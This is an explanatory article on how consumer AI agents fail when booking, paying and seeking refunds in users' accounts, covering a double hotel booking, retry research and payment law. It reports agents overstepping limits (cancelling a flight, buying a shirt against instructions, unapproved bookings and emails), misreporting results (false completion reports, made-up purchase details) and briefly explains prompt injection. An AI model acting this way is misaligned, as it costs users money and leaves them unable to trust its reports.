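# Reliability failures of consumer AI agents that act in people's online accounts

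## How an AI agent operates a person's accounts

A consumer AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a private person by operating websites, apps or devices. For example, it can open a reservation site, pick a time and book a table in the user's name. Bhatia (2026) writes in *I've been using an AI agent for a month* that a chatbot drafts an email, while an agent finds the information, writes the message and sends it. By late 2026 Meta, OpenAI, Google and a startup named Instinct all offered such agents to the public. People use them to book travel, order groceries, sell second-hand goods, cancel subscriptions and argue with customer service.

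### One booking, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a table for four on Saturday at seven. The agent first reads the reservation page. Depending on the product, it uses a screenshot, the underlying code that lists the page's buttons and text fields, or both. A language model receives this information, the user's request and a record of the steps so far, and outputs one action, such as choosing "4" in the menu for party size. Software carries out the action in the browser. The agent then reads the page again to see what changed, and the cycle repeats for the date, the time, the contact details and the final button. Once the model marks the task as complete, it writes the user a message reporting the outcome.

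*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that operate software, describes this loop as a policy, π(a_t | h_t, o_t, g, c). At step t, the agent picks an action a_t based on its internal state h_t, its latest observation o_t, the user's goal g and constraints c, such as a price limit. The survey divides this work into perception, decision and execution, and errors can occur at any stage. The agent might read 7/3 as 3 July when the site means 7 March, settle for nine o'clock because seven was full, or choose the right slot but click the one beside it.

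The observation o_t never covers everything that matters. Chen and colleagues point out that relevant facts may be hidden, delayed or out of date when the agent acts. Another diner can take the seven o'clock slot after the agent reads the page but before it clicks. The site can also record the booking but fail to load the confirmation page, so the agent has to work out from an error message whether the booking went through. The closing message to the user can be wrong too, because the model writes it only from its own record of the task unless the agent goes back to check the reservation site.

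Tasks with more steps give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If a booking took twenty steps, and the agent got each one right 99% of the time and never caught a mistake, it would get the whole booking right about 82% of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, since real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes. The column *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse* (Grush, 2026) similarly argues that mistakes compound when an agent works through many steps by itself.

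### Routes into an account

When a customer logs in, a website starts a session during which it treats whoever controls the browser or app as the account holder. Products can give an agent access to a session in several ways, and most use more than one.

The simplest way to give an agent access to an account is to hand over the password. Instinct operates websites, reads the verification codes they send and pays with the user's bank card, according to Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), an interview in Chinese with the company's founder, Noah Shinn. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the launch statement for its agent, describes a secure store that lets Muse use a password without seeing it. This keeps the password out of the model's text, but after login the agent can still do nearly everything the account holder could. The site's operator sees a correct password, perhaps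 from an unfamiliar device, and cannot tell from the login alone whether a person or a program entered it.

An agent can also work in a browser where the user has already logged in. Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* tells users not to type sign-in or payment details into the chat, but to take control of Gemini's browser or "the local browser" and enter them on the web page itself. An agent that continues from there can do whatever the open session allows without having handled the password. If the browser is on the user's own computer, its requests come from the usual device and network address, so the site has little besides the speed and pattern of the clicks to distinguish the agent from the user.

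Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, with a built-in browser that the user can watch, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Instinct also has a cloud computer, along with its own phone number and email address. A cloud agent can track a flight price for weeks while its owner's laptop is shut. To use an account, it has to log in with either a stored password or one that the user types into the remote browser. Its visits come from a data centre instead of a home or mobile connection, which can help companies identify agents and keep them out. Some banks and retailers do block agents, the Reuters reporter Paul (2026) notes in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*.

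On a phone, the agent can use the apps already installed. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* that Google's Gemini opens an app on a virtual screen, taps through it and stops just before checkout so that the user can confirm. The app's maker receives the order through its own app on the customer's phone. Google limits the function to apps on a list, which in November 2026 had 114 entries in the stable version of Android and 20 more in a test version. The list included the Indian delivery app Zomato but not its rival Swiggy.

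Device permissions can give an agent more access than users expect. On Android, Muse can read the notifications that other apps display, and on a Mac it can use the screenshot and accessibility tools. Paul and outside testers found that these permissions let it read messages in Signal, an encrypted messenger, without using Meta's own tool for connecting apps. Meta replied that Muse accesses other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Because Muse reads the messages on the device, the messaging company's servers receive no record of it.

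The narrowest route is an official connection that the site offers. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has been able to book tables through OpenTable, Resy and Yelp (Komando, *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you*, 2026). The user approves the connection, and ChatGPT passes on a name, phone number, email address and booking details. The reservation service can tell that the request comes through ChatGPT, and it decides which functions to offer. The connection has no payment step, so ChatGPT cannot pay twice for a dinner, but it also cannot book a prepaid one. It cannot change or cancel a reservation either, so a user who assumes it can may be charged a no-show fee. Resy accepts bookings by this route but has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

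### Reading, acting and asking first

Much of an agent's work in an account is reading, such as opening an inbox, comparing prices or checking a balance. With read-only access, the agent can see data but cannot change anything or move money. A state-changing action alters something outside the agent, such as a payment, a booking, a message or a deletion. A book chapter from the technical publisher Manning makes the same distinction. Mistakes with read-only access usually result only in wrong or leaked information, while an agent with write access can change real systems.

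An agent can load a page of open restaurant tables twice without changing the account, but if it presses the payment button twice, it may charge the card twice. It also has no general way to undo its actions. Reversing a purchase requires the merchant's agreement, cancelling a hotel night may carry a fee, and a home address can't be recalled from a stranger who has read it. How small an action looks on the screen doesn't show whether it can be safely repeated or undone. Chen and colleagues observe that a single click, the simplest thing an agent does, is high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation.

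Delegated authority is the set of actions a user has allowed an agent to take for them. It is usually much smaller than the set of actions the session permits. Someone who asks for a table for four has allowed one booking, but the session would let the agent make ten or close the account. The site enforces only the session's limits, so the agent and its maker are responsible for keeping the agent within its delegated authority.

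Makers limit what an agent can do partly through permissions. Muse users can let the agent read their mail but not send any, and Axios reports that they can restrict a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Makers also use confirmation steps, where the agent must stop and get the user's approval before it acts. In Muse, a separate program called Sentinel allows each proposed action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action start approving by reflex. Muse therefore asks about the more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk ones proceed if the user has authorised them before. This protection depends on software correctly distinguishing sensitive actions from routine ones.

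The reliability of an approval step also depends on what makes the agent stop. Instinct sent Bhatia's reply to a company's press representative while he was still working on it, before he had approved the final text. No harm resulted, and he has since told Instinct always to ask, but the model may not follow that instruction. A check in separate software does not depend on the model following instructions, though it must recognise that the action needs approval. Even then, the user relies on what the agent displays. If the summary gives the right hotel and price but omits that the rate is non-refundable, the user approves a non-refundable booking without knowing it.

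### The products in late 2026

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. People use it through its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. Paul reported that it had more than 10 million downloads by mid-November. Meta has disclosed that around a quarter of people who set up an account return each day.

Instinct has no app. Users text, call or email it, and it telephones businesses for them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* that the company raised $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation in late September, about four weeks after reports of a round at $2.5 billion. Although new users still needed an invitation code then, Huxiu put growth at 10 to 11% a day, which doubles the number of users about every week, and annual transaction value at more than $1 billion,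 about half of it from travel.

OpenAI has spread its agent functions across several products. ChatGPT Work, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* (2026) covered in July, handles jobs more complex than a typical chat request. A newer personal agent, dots, schedules meetings and arranges travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. In November, OpenAI introduced a means of payment, available first through dots to Pro subscribers in the United States, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but that figure includes people who only chat with it.

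Google has two functions under the Gemini name. The phone automation began in March 2026 with six apps for rides and food. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) tried it on groceries, food orders and rides, and called the experience imperfect but futuristic. The other function, Tasks, started in May as Gemini Spark. According to *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026), Google made it free in six countries on 17 November and extended it to calling businesses, scheduling appointments and making purchases. These companies' figures cover downloads, users or transactions but not failed tasks, so they can't be used to work out an error rate.

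The makers' promises are mostly about control. Meta promises that Muse will check with the user before it sends an email or buys anything, and that it will show a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. Google promises in *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) that an automation starts only on the user's command and stops when the task is finished. OpenAI's wallet hides the card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. Instinct describes two safeguards, one for incoming material and one for the agent's actions, meant to stop malicious instructions and hallucinations (statements an AI model makes up and presents as fact).

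Meta tells new users that Muse may make mistakes, and makes them responsible for what the agent does under its terms of service. On a help page that still uses the name Spark, Google advises people to avoid tasks that involve information or actions they consider sensitive. For many people that would rule out shopping with a stored card, which the November version of the product can do.

### Errors and attacks

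Documentation from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists model error and prompt injection as two causes of unintended actions by agents. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, and the model follows them instead of the user's request. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) introduces the problem with an imaginary assistant that reads incoming email and can send replies. A stranger could write an email instructing such an assistant to forward the inbox.

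In a reliability failure, the agent makes a mistake without an outsider's interference. It may book the wrong evening or report a booking that does not exist, even though the web page is not deceptive and the user's request is clear. Some defences work against both reliability failures and planted instructions. A confirmation step, for example, can catch a planted instruction as well as a misread date, but a filter for hostile text does not help an agent that has mixed up March and July. The two problems can look alike to the user, because either way the account shows an action the user did not ask for. A hotel stay paid for twice, or a second-hand item sold below its owner's price, counts as a reliability failure if nothing points to an outsider's instructions.

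## A hotel stay booked twice after a false payment error

Within days of Muse's launch in September 2026, Brown, a journalist for the technology news outlet The Information, used it to book a hotel and ended up with two reservations for one stay. *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* is Brown's first-hand account. A French summary, Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), gives the details. AI systems wrote and checked that summary, and no person read it before publication, so its details call for some caution.

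The journalist wanted two nights at a Marriott in Santa Monica, California, and supplied card details through a process involving the bank Chase and the payment company Stripe. Muse then displayed an error message that the transaction had failed and the card had not been charged, but the payment had gone through. Muse produced a Marriott confirmation number after it was shown a screenshot of the charge. But it had booked the same stay twice, and hotel staff had to cancel one of the rooms.

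Brown's headline puts the near-loss at $414, while Le Fil IA gives $408 for the second room, before taxes and fees. Le Fil IA's summary doesn't explain the $6 difference, which is under 2% of the price and much less than taxes normally add to a hotel bill in California. Its commentary also refers to double billing, but in the events it describes, the journalist saw only one charge and avoided paying for the second room.

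The cause is not publicly known. A second try after a failed first attempt would explain both the error message and the extra room, but Le Fil IA doesn't say whether Muse made the second booking before or after it displayed the message. The journalist had also lost access to one Muse account and opened another, but the summary doesn't connect this to the two bookings.

How Muse reached Marriott's system is also uncertain. PhocusWire reported that at launch Muse could book some flights through Duffel, a British company with a direct connection to travel systems, and that accommodation was to follow later. Muse's built-in browser is therefore the more likely route for a hotel booking, but its use here is unconfirmed. A retry after an unclear reply remains only a possible explanation for the double booking, though researchers have studied such retries closely in simulations.

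### Failed, or succeeded without an answer

When an agent presses "Pay now", the browser sends a request to the hotel's server. The server asks a payment company to charge the card, records the reservation and sends back a confirmation page. If the connection breaks before the request arrives, the card isn't charged and no room is reserved. If it breaks after the server has finished but before the confirmation page reaches the browser, the card has been charged and the reservation exists. The browser eventually reports a timeout in both cases.

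A third possibility is that a slow server is still processing the request when the browser stops waiting, and the booking may appear a minute or an hour later. The site's reply can also be wrong. For example, it may show a general error page when the payment succeeded but a later step failed. The language model can also misread a correct page. Any of these can lead an agent to report that a payment failed when it went through.

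People face the same problem. National Geographic warns travelers that a booking can still go through after the screen freezes, and that pressing "submit" again will leave them with two rooms.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, calls two hidden outcomes "observation-equivalent" if they produce the same response with the same probability and every check made before the booking becomes visible gives the same result. After a timeout, the request may never have run, may have succeeded or may still be under way, and these three outcomes are observation-equivalent. A more capable model can't tell them apart by thinking harder about the error message, because the message is identical in each case. It can instead look for more evidence, wait, ask someone, or choose an action that is safe in every case.

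### Retrying, giving up and checking first

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) compares an agent's choices after a timeout across three hidden outcomes. Its tasks came from software engineering, but the same logic applies to a hotel booking. The table shows how many rooms the traveller gets. The "unique key" in the last row is a code that lets the service recognise a repeated request.

| Agent's choice | First request never ran | First request still running | First request done but not yet visible |
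|---|---|---|---|
| Send a new request | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Give up | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Resend with the same unique key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sending a new request works only if the first one never ran. Giving up can't create a second booking, but it may leave the traveller without a room. If the agent wrongly reports that the first booking failed, the traveller may book elsewhere and owe money to both hotels.

The obvious improvement is for the agent to check whether the first attempt worked before it retries. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested this in a simulation. An agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message, while the software injected timeouts, delayed updates and other faults. An agent that retried without checking completed about 58% of its runs and duplicated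 an action in about 42%. An agent that checked but never retried completed about 80%, with duplicates in 20%. An agent that checked, and retried only if the action seemed not to have happened, completed about 72%, with duplicates in 28%.

Most of the improvement came from checking, and allowing a retry afterwards brought no clear benefit. In a separate comparison at the highest fault level, checking before a retry cut duplicates on the same task from 72% of runs to 20%. The tests were small, with 25 runs per setting in the main comparison, and used only one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, but they do show that a check can miss something.

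Li ran a much larger test, with 25,930 runs across nine models and six simulated services, including billing and email. Each run kept a hidden record of what the services had done. When a service completed an action but its reply went missing, six leading models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before repeating it. When the service completed the action but returned a server error, the rate was 8%. This second case is closer to the one reported at the Marriott, where the payment went through despite an error message. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% and 47% of runs under the same two conditions.

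The leading models did far worse when the first request was still in progress. They checked whether it had gone through, found no sign of it, and sent it again, and then both requests went through. This happened in 56% of runs overall, ranging from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 72% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

Li also proved that checking alone can't solve this problem. If the first booking request was lost, an agent that is certain to finish the job must send another by some time T after the timeout. Now suppose the first request is only slow, and takes effect later than T + λ, where λ is the delay before a new booking shows up in the account. Until the agent sends its second request, it observes exactly what it would if the first had been lost, so it sends the second request here too. The slow request then also takes effect, and the traveller has two rooms.

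Waiting avoids the proof's conclusion only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In one of Li's experiments, every slow request took 90 seconds. Agents that waited 60 seconds before checking produced exactly one result in 43% of runs, and those that waited two minutes did so in 99%. When the delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, agents that waited an hour produced exactly one result in only 84% of runs. Hotel booking sites rarely tell customers how long a stalled request can remain active, and someone else may book the last room during a long wait.

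An unreliable check can be worse than none. In Li's simulation, the leading models duplicated 28 to 31% of repeat-sensitive actions that they could look up afterwards, but only 13% of those they couldn't. When they had no record to check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who could see what had happened. The nearest equivalent for a hotel guest is phoning the front desk.

These rates don't carry over to Muse or any other consumer product. The agents in both studies called simulated services directly instead of clicking through websites, and the researchers deliberately caused the faults. Li also instructed the agents to perform every action exactly once, which people seldom think to specify when they ask for a hotel room. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check could have resolved.

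### One payment sent twice

An idempotent request has the same effect whether it is sent once or several times. Changing a booking's arrival date to 3 July is idempotent, because doing it again leaves the date at 3 July. Charging a card $400 is not idempotent, because repeating the request can charge the card again. Payment companies such as Stripe make charge requests safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique code that the sender attaches to the first request and reuses on every repeat.

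Suppose a hotel's server asks a payment company to charge a guest $400 but doesn't include a key to identify the charge. The payment company charges the card, but its reply never reaches the hotel, so the server sends the request again. The payment company now has two valid requests. Since two guests could well owe the hotel $400 each, it carries out both, and the guest pays $800.

Now suppose the server attaches the key stay-4821 to the request. The payment company charges the card and stores the key with the result. When the repeat arrives with the same key, the company finds the stored result and returns it without charging the card again. The guest pays $400 once, and the hotel gets the confirmation it missed. If the first request never arrived, the company finds no stored key and charges the card. The server can therefore resend the request without knowing what happened to the first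 one.

The protection works only if the retry uses the same key for the same payment. According to Li, Stripe rejects a repeated key if the amount has changed. Services also keep keys only for a limited time, which Liu and colleagues set at 24 hours in their test. After that, a repeated request could count as a new payment.

In Li's simulation, only billing and one social platform originally accepted keys. When every repeat-sensitive action accepted them, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, and agents attached keys in 98% of runs without further help. None of the 432 repeats that reused the original key after a slow request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the second attempt, for example by adding "-retry1".

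Models can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and showed it another that would not work. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled the invalid one "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other OpenAI models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. Having ordinary software store the key and attach it automatically, as Li recommends, is safer than leaving the choice to the model.

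An agent that clicks through a web page usually can't supply a payment key itself, because the site's software sends the key to the payment company and the page shows only card fields and a button. A well-built site may create a key for each checkout, which protects a customer who clicks the button twice. But if the agent returns to the hotel's page and starts again, the site may open a new checkout with a new key, and the payment company will treat the second payment as a separate purchase. The key also prevents only duplicate payments, so the reservation system needs its own protection against duplicate bookings.

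Direct connections don't guarantee this protection either. In Li's original set-up, only two of the eleven kinds of action that were unsafe to repeat accepted a key, and Li thinks the share is even smaller in many real services.

Duplicates can occur without the model deciding to repeat an action. Some software automatically resends a request after a timeout, before the model receives any error. When Li added such automatic retries, the share of faulty runs that ended with each action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A network can also deliver one request twice and return a normal success message, so the agent has no reason to look for a problem. In tests of this fault, the leading models left duplicates in 74% of runs. Either mechanism could produce two hotel bookings, but no public evidence links either to the Marriott case.

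### Checking the account before retrying or reporting

For a hotel stay, the best place to check first is the booking history in the guest's account, which shows whether the hotel has a reservation. It may omit a booking the agent made without logging in, and a new booking may take time to appear. When Li's agents lost a reply and checked the record before resending the request, they caused duplicates in 0.8% of cases if the record was up to date, but in 13.4% if it lagged behind.

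A confirmation email is good evidence that a booking exists, but a missing email proves little, since it may be late or in the spam folder. The card statement shows whether money has moved, but a recent charge may not appear yet, and an entry doesn't always mean there is a room, because hotels also place temporary holds on cards. In the Marriott case, the journalist had to produce the card record that contradicted Muse's message. An agent with read-only access to the card account could look for the charge without the user's help.

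The check also has to count bookings, because Muse's confirmation number showed that a booking existed but not that there was only one. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues stress that software should test everything the task required, since a record can exist even when the result is incomplete. For this stay, the check would test whether the account held exactly one reservation at the right hotel, for the right nights and guest, with a matching charge.

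In their software, such a check can return "true", "false" or "unknown". If the reservation exists, the agent should stop and report it. If the site clearly states that it declined the card, and the booking history and card record agree, trying again is reasonable. If the records conflict or may be out of date, the agent should tell the user that it submitted a payment and can't confirm the result. Someone can then call the hotel before anyone books again. National Geographic similarly advises travellers whose screen freezes to call to find out whether the booking went through, and to wait 24 hours before rebooking. Finding the extra room early also makes it easier for the hotel to cancel it, which is simpler than disputing the charge with a bank later.

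Adding a check can unexpectedly make a model less cautious. Li tested a safeguard that told the model it would verify the outcome before letting any identical request through. When requests were slow, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator for help in 3% of runs, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The safeguard could not detect requests still in progress, so the model was asking for help less often and relying on a check that didn't work in that situation.

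The agent's closing message is poor evidence that all went well. In the 1,279 runs where Li's agents caused a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete 90% of the time, and in 80% of the runs it also listed nothing as uncertain. Muse made the opposite error at the Marriott, reporting a failure after the payment had succeeded. A user can act much more safely on "the page timed out after I pressed Pay, and your account shows no booking yet" than on "the payment failed", because the first message makes clear what the agent saw and what remains unsettled.

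### Other wrong bookings and orders

Reports of other mistakes by consumer agents are less detailed, and they don't show the same pattern of an unclear reply followed by a duplicate. *Meta AI助理Muse購物傳超收費用 潛在風險引金融界警惕* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, retells a test by a columnist at the technology site CNET. Muse was buying a belt when the final total differed from the expected amount by $5, and it couldn't explain why. The columnist then completed the purchase by hand. The report describes this as an attempt to charge extra without permission, but a delivery fee or an expired discount could also explain the difference. Comparing the final price with the amount the user approved would catch the discrepancy before payment, whatever its cause.

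Instinct cancelled a user's flight in the middle of a query and ran up a $200 restaurant no-show fee, according to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026). Neither incident is known to have involved a lost reply or a repeated request. An idempotency key would not have prevented the flight cancellation, because it only stops a repeated request from being carried out again.

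## Refunds requested by agents and refunds for agents' mistakes

The closest public case to an agent mishandling a refund is Instinct's cancellation of a user's flight. According to Direct Message News, the user wrote on X that they had asked the agent to look up the flight's cancellation terms. Instinct cancelled the flight instead, allegedly before showing what cancelling would cost. The article doesn't give the fare or say how much of it, if any, the user got back.

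The same article describes a man in Los Angeles who faced a $200 charge because Instinct had booked a restaurant table without his authorisation. The headline calls the charge a no-show fee, while the text calls it a cancellation fee. The difference would matter in a dispute, because a no-show fee implies that nobody cancelled the booking, rather than that somebody cancelled it too late.

The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026) summarises a writer's test in which Muse handled a recurring cookie order. Before the order was cancelled, Muse noticed that it had added same-day delivery fees the writer didn't want.

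There are few other detailed first-hand accounts of refunds going wrong, but that is weak evidence that such problems are rare. Muse had been public for less than three months by early December, refunds can take weeks, and a user who trusts the agent's report may never notice that the money didn't arrive. The success stories are also anecdotal. WSOC-TV's *‘Amazing’: Customer says AI helped her get refund* (2026) features a woman who credits AI with helping her get a refund, though the station's consumer desk recommends AI only as a source of ideas. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* relies on consumers who say the technology saves them money.

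Companies already offer agents for this kind of work. Instinct can chase refunds, according to BriefTea's news brief *New AI app Instinct handles life admin by texting a phone number*. The personal finance app Rocket Money has an agent, Rowan, that texts customers when it spots a possible saving and then acts on it, according to PYMNTS's *This AI Agent Ends Subscriptions Without a Phone Call* (2026). Grok Bot phones businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers.

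### The steps of a refund

Suppose a user tells an agent to return a blue shirt and get the money back. The agent has to find the order, pick the item, give a reason, choose between cash and store credit, confirm the request and check that the money arrives.

Finding the order is harder when two purchases look alike. In the Marriott case, where Muse booked one stay twice, an agent told to cancel the spare room could have cancelled the wrong reservation, or both. Matching each confirmation number to a charge on the card would reduce that risk. For flights, the agent also has to identify which company to ask for the refund. American Express's *How to Get a Credit Card Refund for a Canceled Flight* advises travellers who booked through an agency to ask the agency before contacting the airline.

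If the order contained three shirts, the agent has to return only the blue one. Clicking a button that returns the whole order would also send back two shirts the user wanted to keep, and the shop may no longer sell them at the same price.

Shops usually ask why a customer is returning something, and "arrived damaged" often gets better terms than "changed my mind", which can include who pays the postage. If the user hasn't given a reason, the agent has to ask or guess. An agent trying to recover as much money as possible may guess in the user's favour, and if the guess is wrong, the shop has a false statement on file in the customer's name.

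Whether a refund comes as cash or credit depends on rules that the refund page may not show. Under a US rule from October 2024, airlines must return money instead of a voucher if they cancel or significantly change a flight and the passenger decides not to travel. *Your Cancelled Flight May Not Count As Cancelled* (Stewart, 2026) reported in June that the Department of Transportation had paused enforcement for renumbered flights until the end of that month while it rewrote the definition of a cancellation. An agent that relies on last year's rule could therefore claim too much, and one that accepts the first offer could take a voucher when the passenger was entitled to cash.

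A passenger who cancels voluntarily has fewer rights. For tickets bought at least seven days before departure, US airlines must either let customers cancel within 24 hours of purchase for a full refund or let them hold the quoted price for 24 hours without paying. An agent that waits until the next day to cancel may miss the deadline. If the passenger receives an airline credit for a trip booked through American Express' travel site, the credit has an expiry or travel-by date and can take up to 24 hours to appear, according to American Express. An agent that checks after an hour could wrongly report that the credit is missing.

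Refunds of loyalty points could also confuse an agent. When a customer pays for a flight on that site with points, the points become a credit on the card account. American Express' *Change & Cancel* explains that a customer who cancels within 24 hours and wants the points back will see a new charge on the card, which brings the credit to zero. An agent reading the statement could mistake this charge for a second purchase and dispute it.

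The agent should confirm the amount, the form of the refund and any fee with the user before it submits anything. Instinct's flight cancellation appears to have gone wrong at this step. Some sites show the cost of cancelling only after the customer has started to cancel, so an agent asked only for information can end up close to the final button. It is not known whether this happened to Instinct. Blocking every cancellation until the user approves it would protect against this mistake whatever its cause.

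A company can approve a refund in writing and still not pay it. *Help! Amazon said "yes" to a $179 refund* (Elliott, 2026) describes a customer whose refund Amazon promised in writing and then withdrew because the return window had closed. That case involved no consumer agent, but an agent that stopped at the written promise would have reported success. An agent can also report something nobody promised. Paul found internal Meta posts about Muse making up information about purchases. An agent can adequately confirm a refund only by checking that the right amount has been credited to the card or bank account, which may mean checking again several days later.

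### Refund demands written with chatbots

Restaurant owners in New York report a growing number of complaints written with AI, sometimes about problems as minor as a wait for a table. אדלסון (2026), in *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם*, a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet, quotes an executive at a large restaurant group who estimates from their style that chatbots write about half of the complaint letters she receives. A typical letter has seven polished paragraphs about a seating delay, followed by requests for a formal explanation, a promise that it won't happen again and suitable compensation.

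One customer received an apology but not the credit she wanted, and replied within minutes with another long email. She had forgotten to delete the chatbot's message to her from the top. The owner of an upscale Brooklyn restaurant described a diner who ate every course, left a 20% tip, and five minutes after leaving sent an AI-written email listing complaints and demanding a full refund. Another customer contested a cancellation fee with a document formatted like a law firm's warning letter.

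These letters show how AI has made claims easier to make, although people sent the letters themselves and no agent acted without permission. A customer once needed time and some confidence to write a persuasive complaint. Now a chatbot can produce ten versions in a few minutes, and an agent with access to email could also send them and answer the replies. The restaurant still has to read each one and work out whether anything went wrong.

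Sending more complaints doesn't necessarily bring more refunds. In *Using AI to write complaints to travel companies won't work*, Couch-Friedman (2026), an ombudsman who takes up travellers' cases with airlines, hotels and cruise lines, finds that AI makes their complaints less effective. An agent that files such complaints automatically could use up a customer's best chance of a sympathetic hearing before the customer has read what it wrote.

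Merchants are also automating their replies. New York restaurateurs are using AI to dispute refund claims, and Amazon's cloud division sells agents that predict returns and process refunds for customer service departments, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). If a customer's agent files a claim and a merchant's agent approves it, the money may be refunded before anyone checks the order number, reason or amount.

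### When a payment counts as authorised

A user who wants money back after an agent's mistake may have trouble getting it, because the bank may treat the purchase as one the user authorised. US law gives consumers strong protection against payments they didn't authorise. For example, if a thief uses someone's credit card, federal law limits the cardholder's loss to $50. That limit doesn't apply to purchases the cardholder authorised, even unwise ones.

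*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, explains how the rules depend on the type of payment. Regulation Z covers credit cards, and Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Wire transfers are covered by state laws modeled on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code.

| Payment | When the user is generally bound | What may still help the user |
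|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | The user did not accept the goods, or the seller did not deliver them as agreed |
| Debit card or electronic bank transfer | The user gave the agent credentials to make payments, even if it exceeded its instructions | The user had already told the bank that the agent's access was over |
| Wire transfer | The bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The bank broke that procedure |

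The three kinds of authority in the credit card rule come from the law on people who act for others. Actual authority is permission the user gave. Implied authority covers what the job plainly requires, such as paying the delivery charge on a shirt the user ordered. Apparent authority exists when the user's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. An agent with a working login and a stored card can look authorised to a shop even if its user told it not to buy. Goodwin considers it arguable, though not certain, that the rule covers such a purchase.

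Regulation E protects consumers less once they have handed over their credentials. If a user gives an agent a bank login to pay one electricity bill and it pays three, the law presumes that all three payments were authorised. The exception for withdrawn access applies only if the consumer notifies the bank. Switching off a permission in the agent's app may stop the next payment, but it doesn't by itself notify the bank.

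Both regulations define unauthorised payments as those made by a "person" other than the customer, and software isn't a person. This gap may help users less than it seems, because a bank could refuse the claim on either of two readings. If the agent is only a tool, the customer made the payment with it, just as someone pays through a banking app. If the company behind the agent counts as the person, the customer gave that company access. Goodwin calls the question largely settled between users and banks. In its view, someone who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the result unless the bank had notice that the access was revoked or broke its own security procedures.

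The argument is weaker when the user logged in personally and let the agent continue in the open browser, because a court would have to decide whether that counts as furnishing credentials.

The user's claim against the agent's maker is more uncertain. Direct Message News points out that agency law, which governs when one party can bind another to a contract, assumes that the agent is a person or company with duties to whoever it serves. A language model has no such legal standing. Goodwin expects courts to decide these disputes case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

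This can be difficult even with a complete record. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the traveller set but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveller can argue that a usable connection was an obvious condition of the request, and the agent's maker can reply that nobody mentioned it.

### The shirt the agent was told not to buy

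In the Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) describes a simpler dispute. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway, and the user challenges the charge.

Each company involved can produce an accurate record, but none of these records connects the charge to the task the user set. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the agent company's shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's shows a charge. The retailer may know which company's agent placed the order but not which particular agent, and the payment service may identify the customer by a different label. An investigator could match the labels and still lack proof of what the user had allowed for this task.

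The gap comes from how websites grant access. Many use OAuth, a standard that lets an application present an access token instead of the user's password. The user may have approved the token weeks earlier for shopping in general. When the agent presents it at checkout, the retailer sees valid permission to buy and completes the sale. The retailer can't see the user's instruction not to buy because it stays with the agent's maker.

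In a dispute with the card issuer, the user's instruction is good evidence that the agent lacked actual authority, but the bank can still argue that the agent had apparent authority. In a claim against the agent's maker, the instruction is direct evidence that the product didn't do what the user asked. The user may have little basis for a claim against the retailer if the shirt matches its description and arrived on time. For a $30 shirt, an ordinary return is likely to be quicker than any of these disputes, provided the sale wasn't final.

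### Who bears the loss

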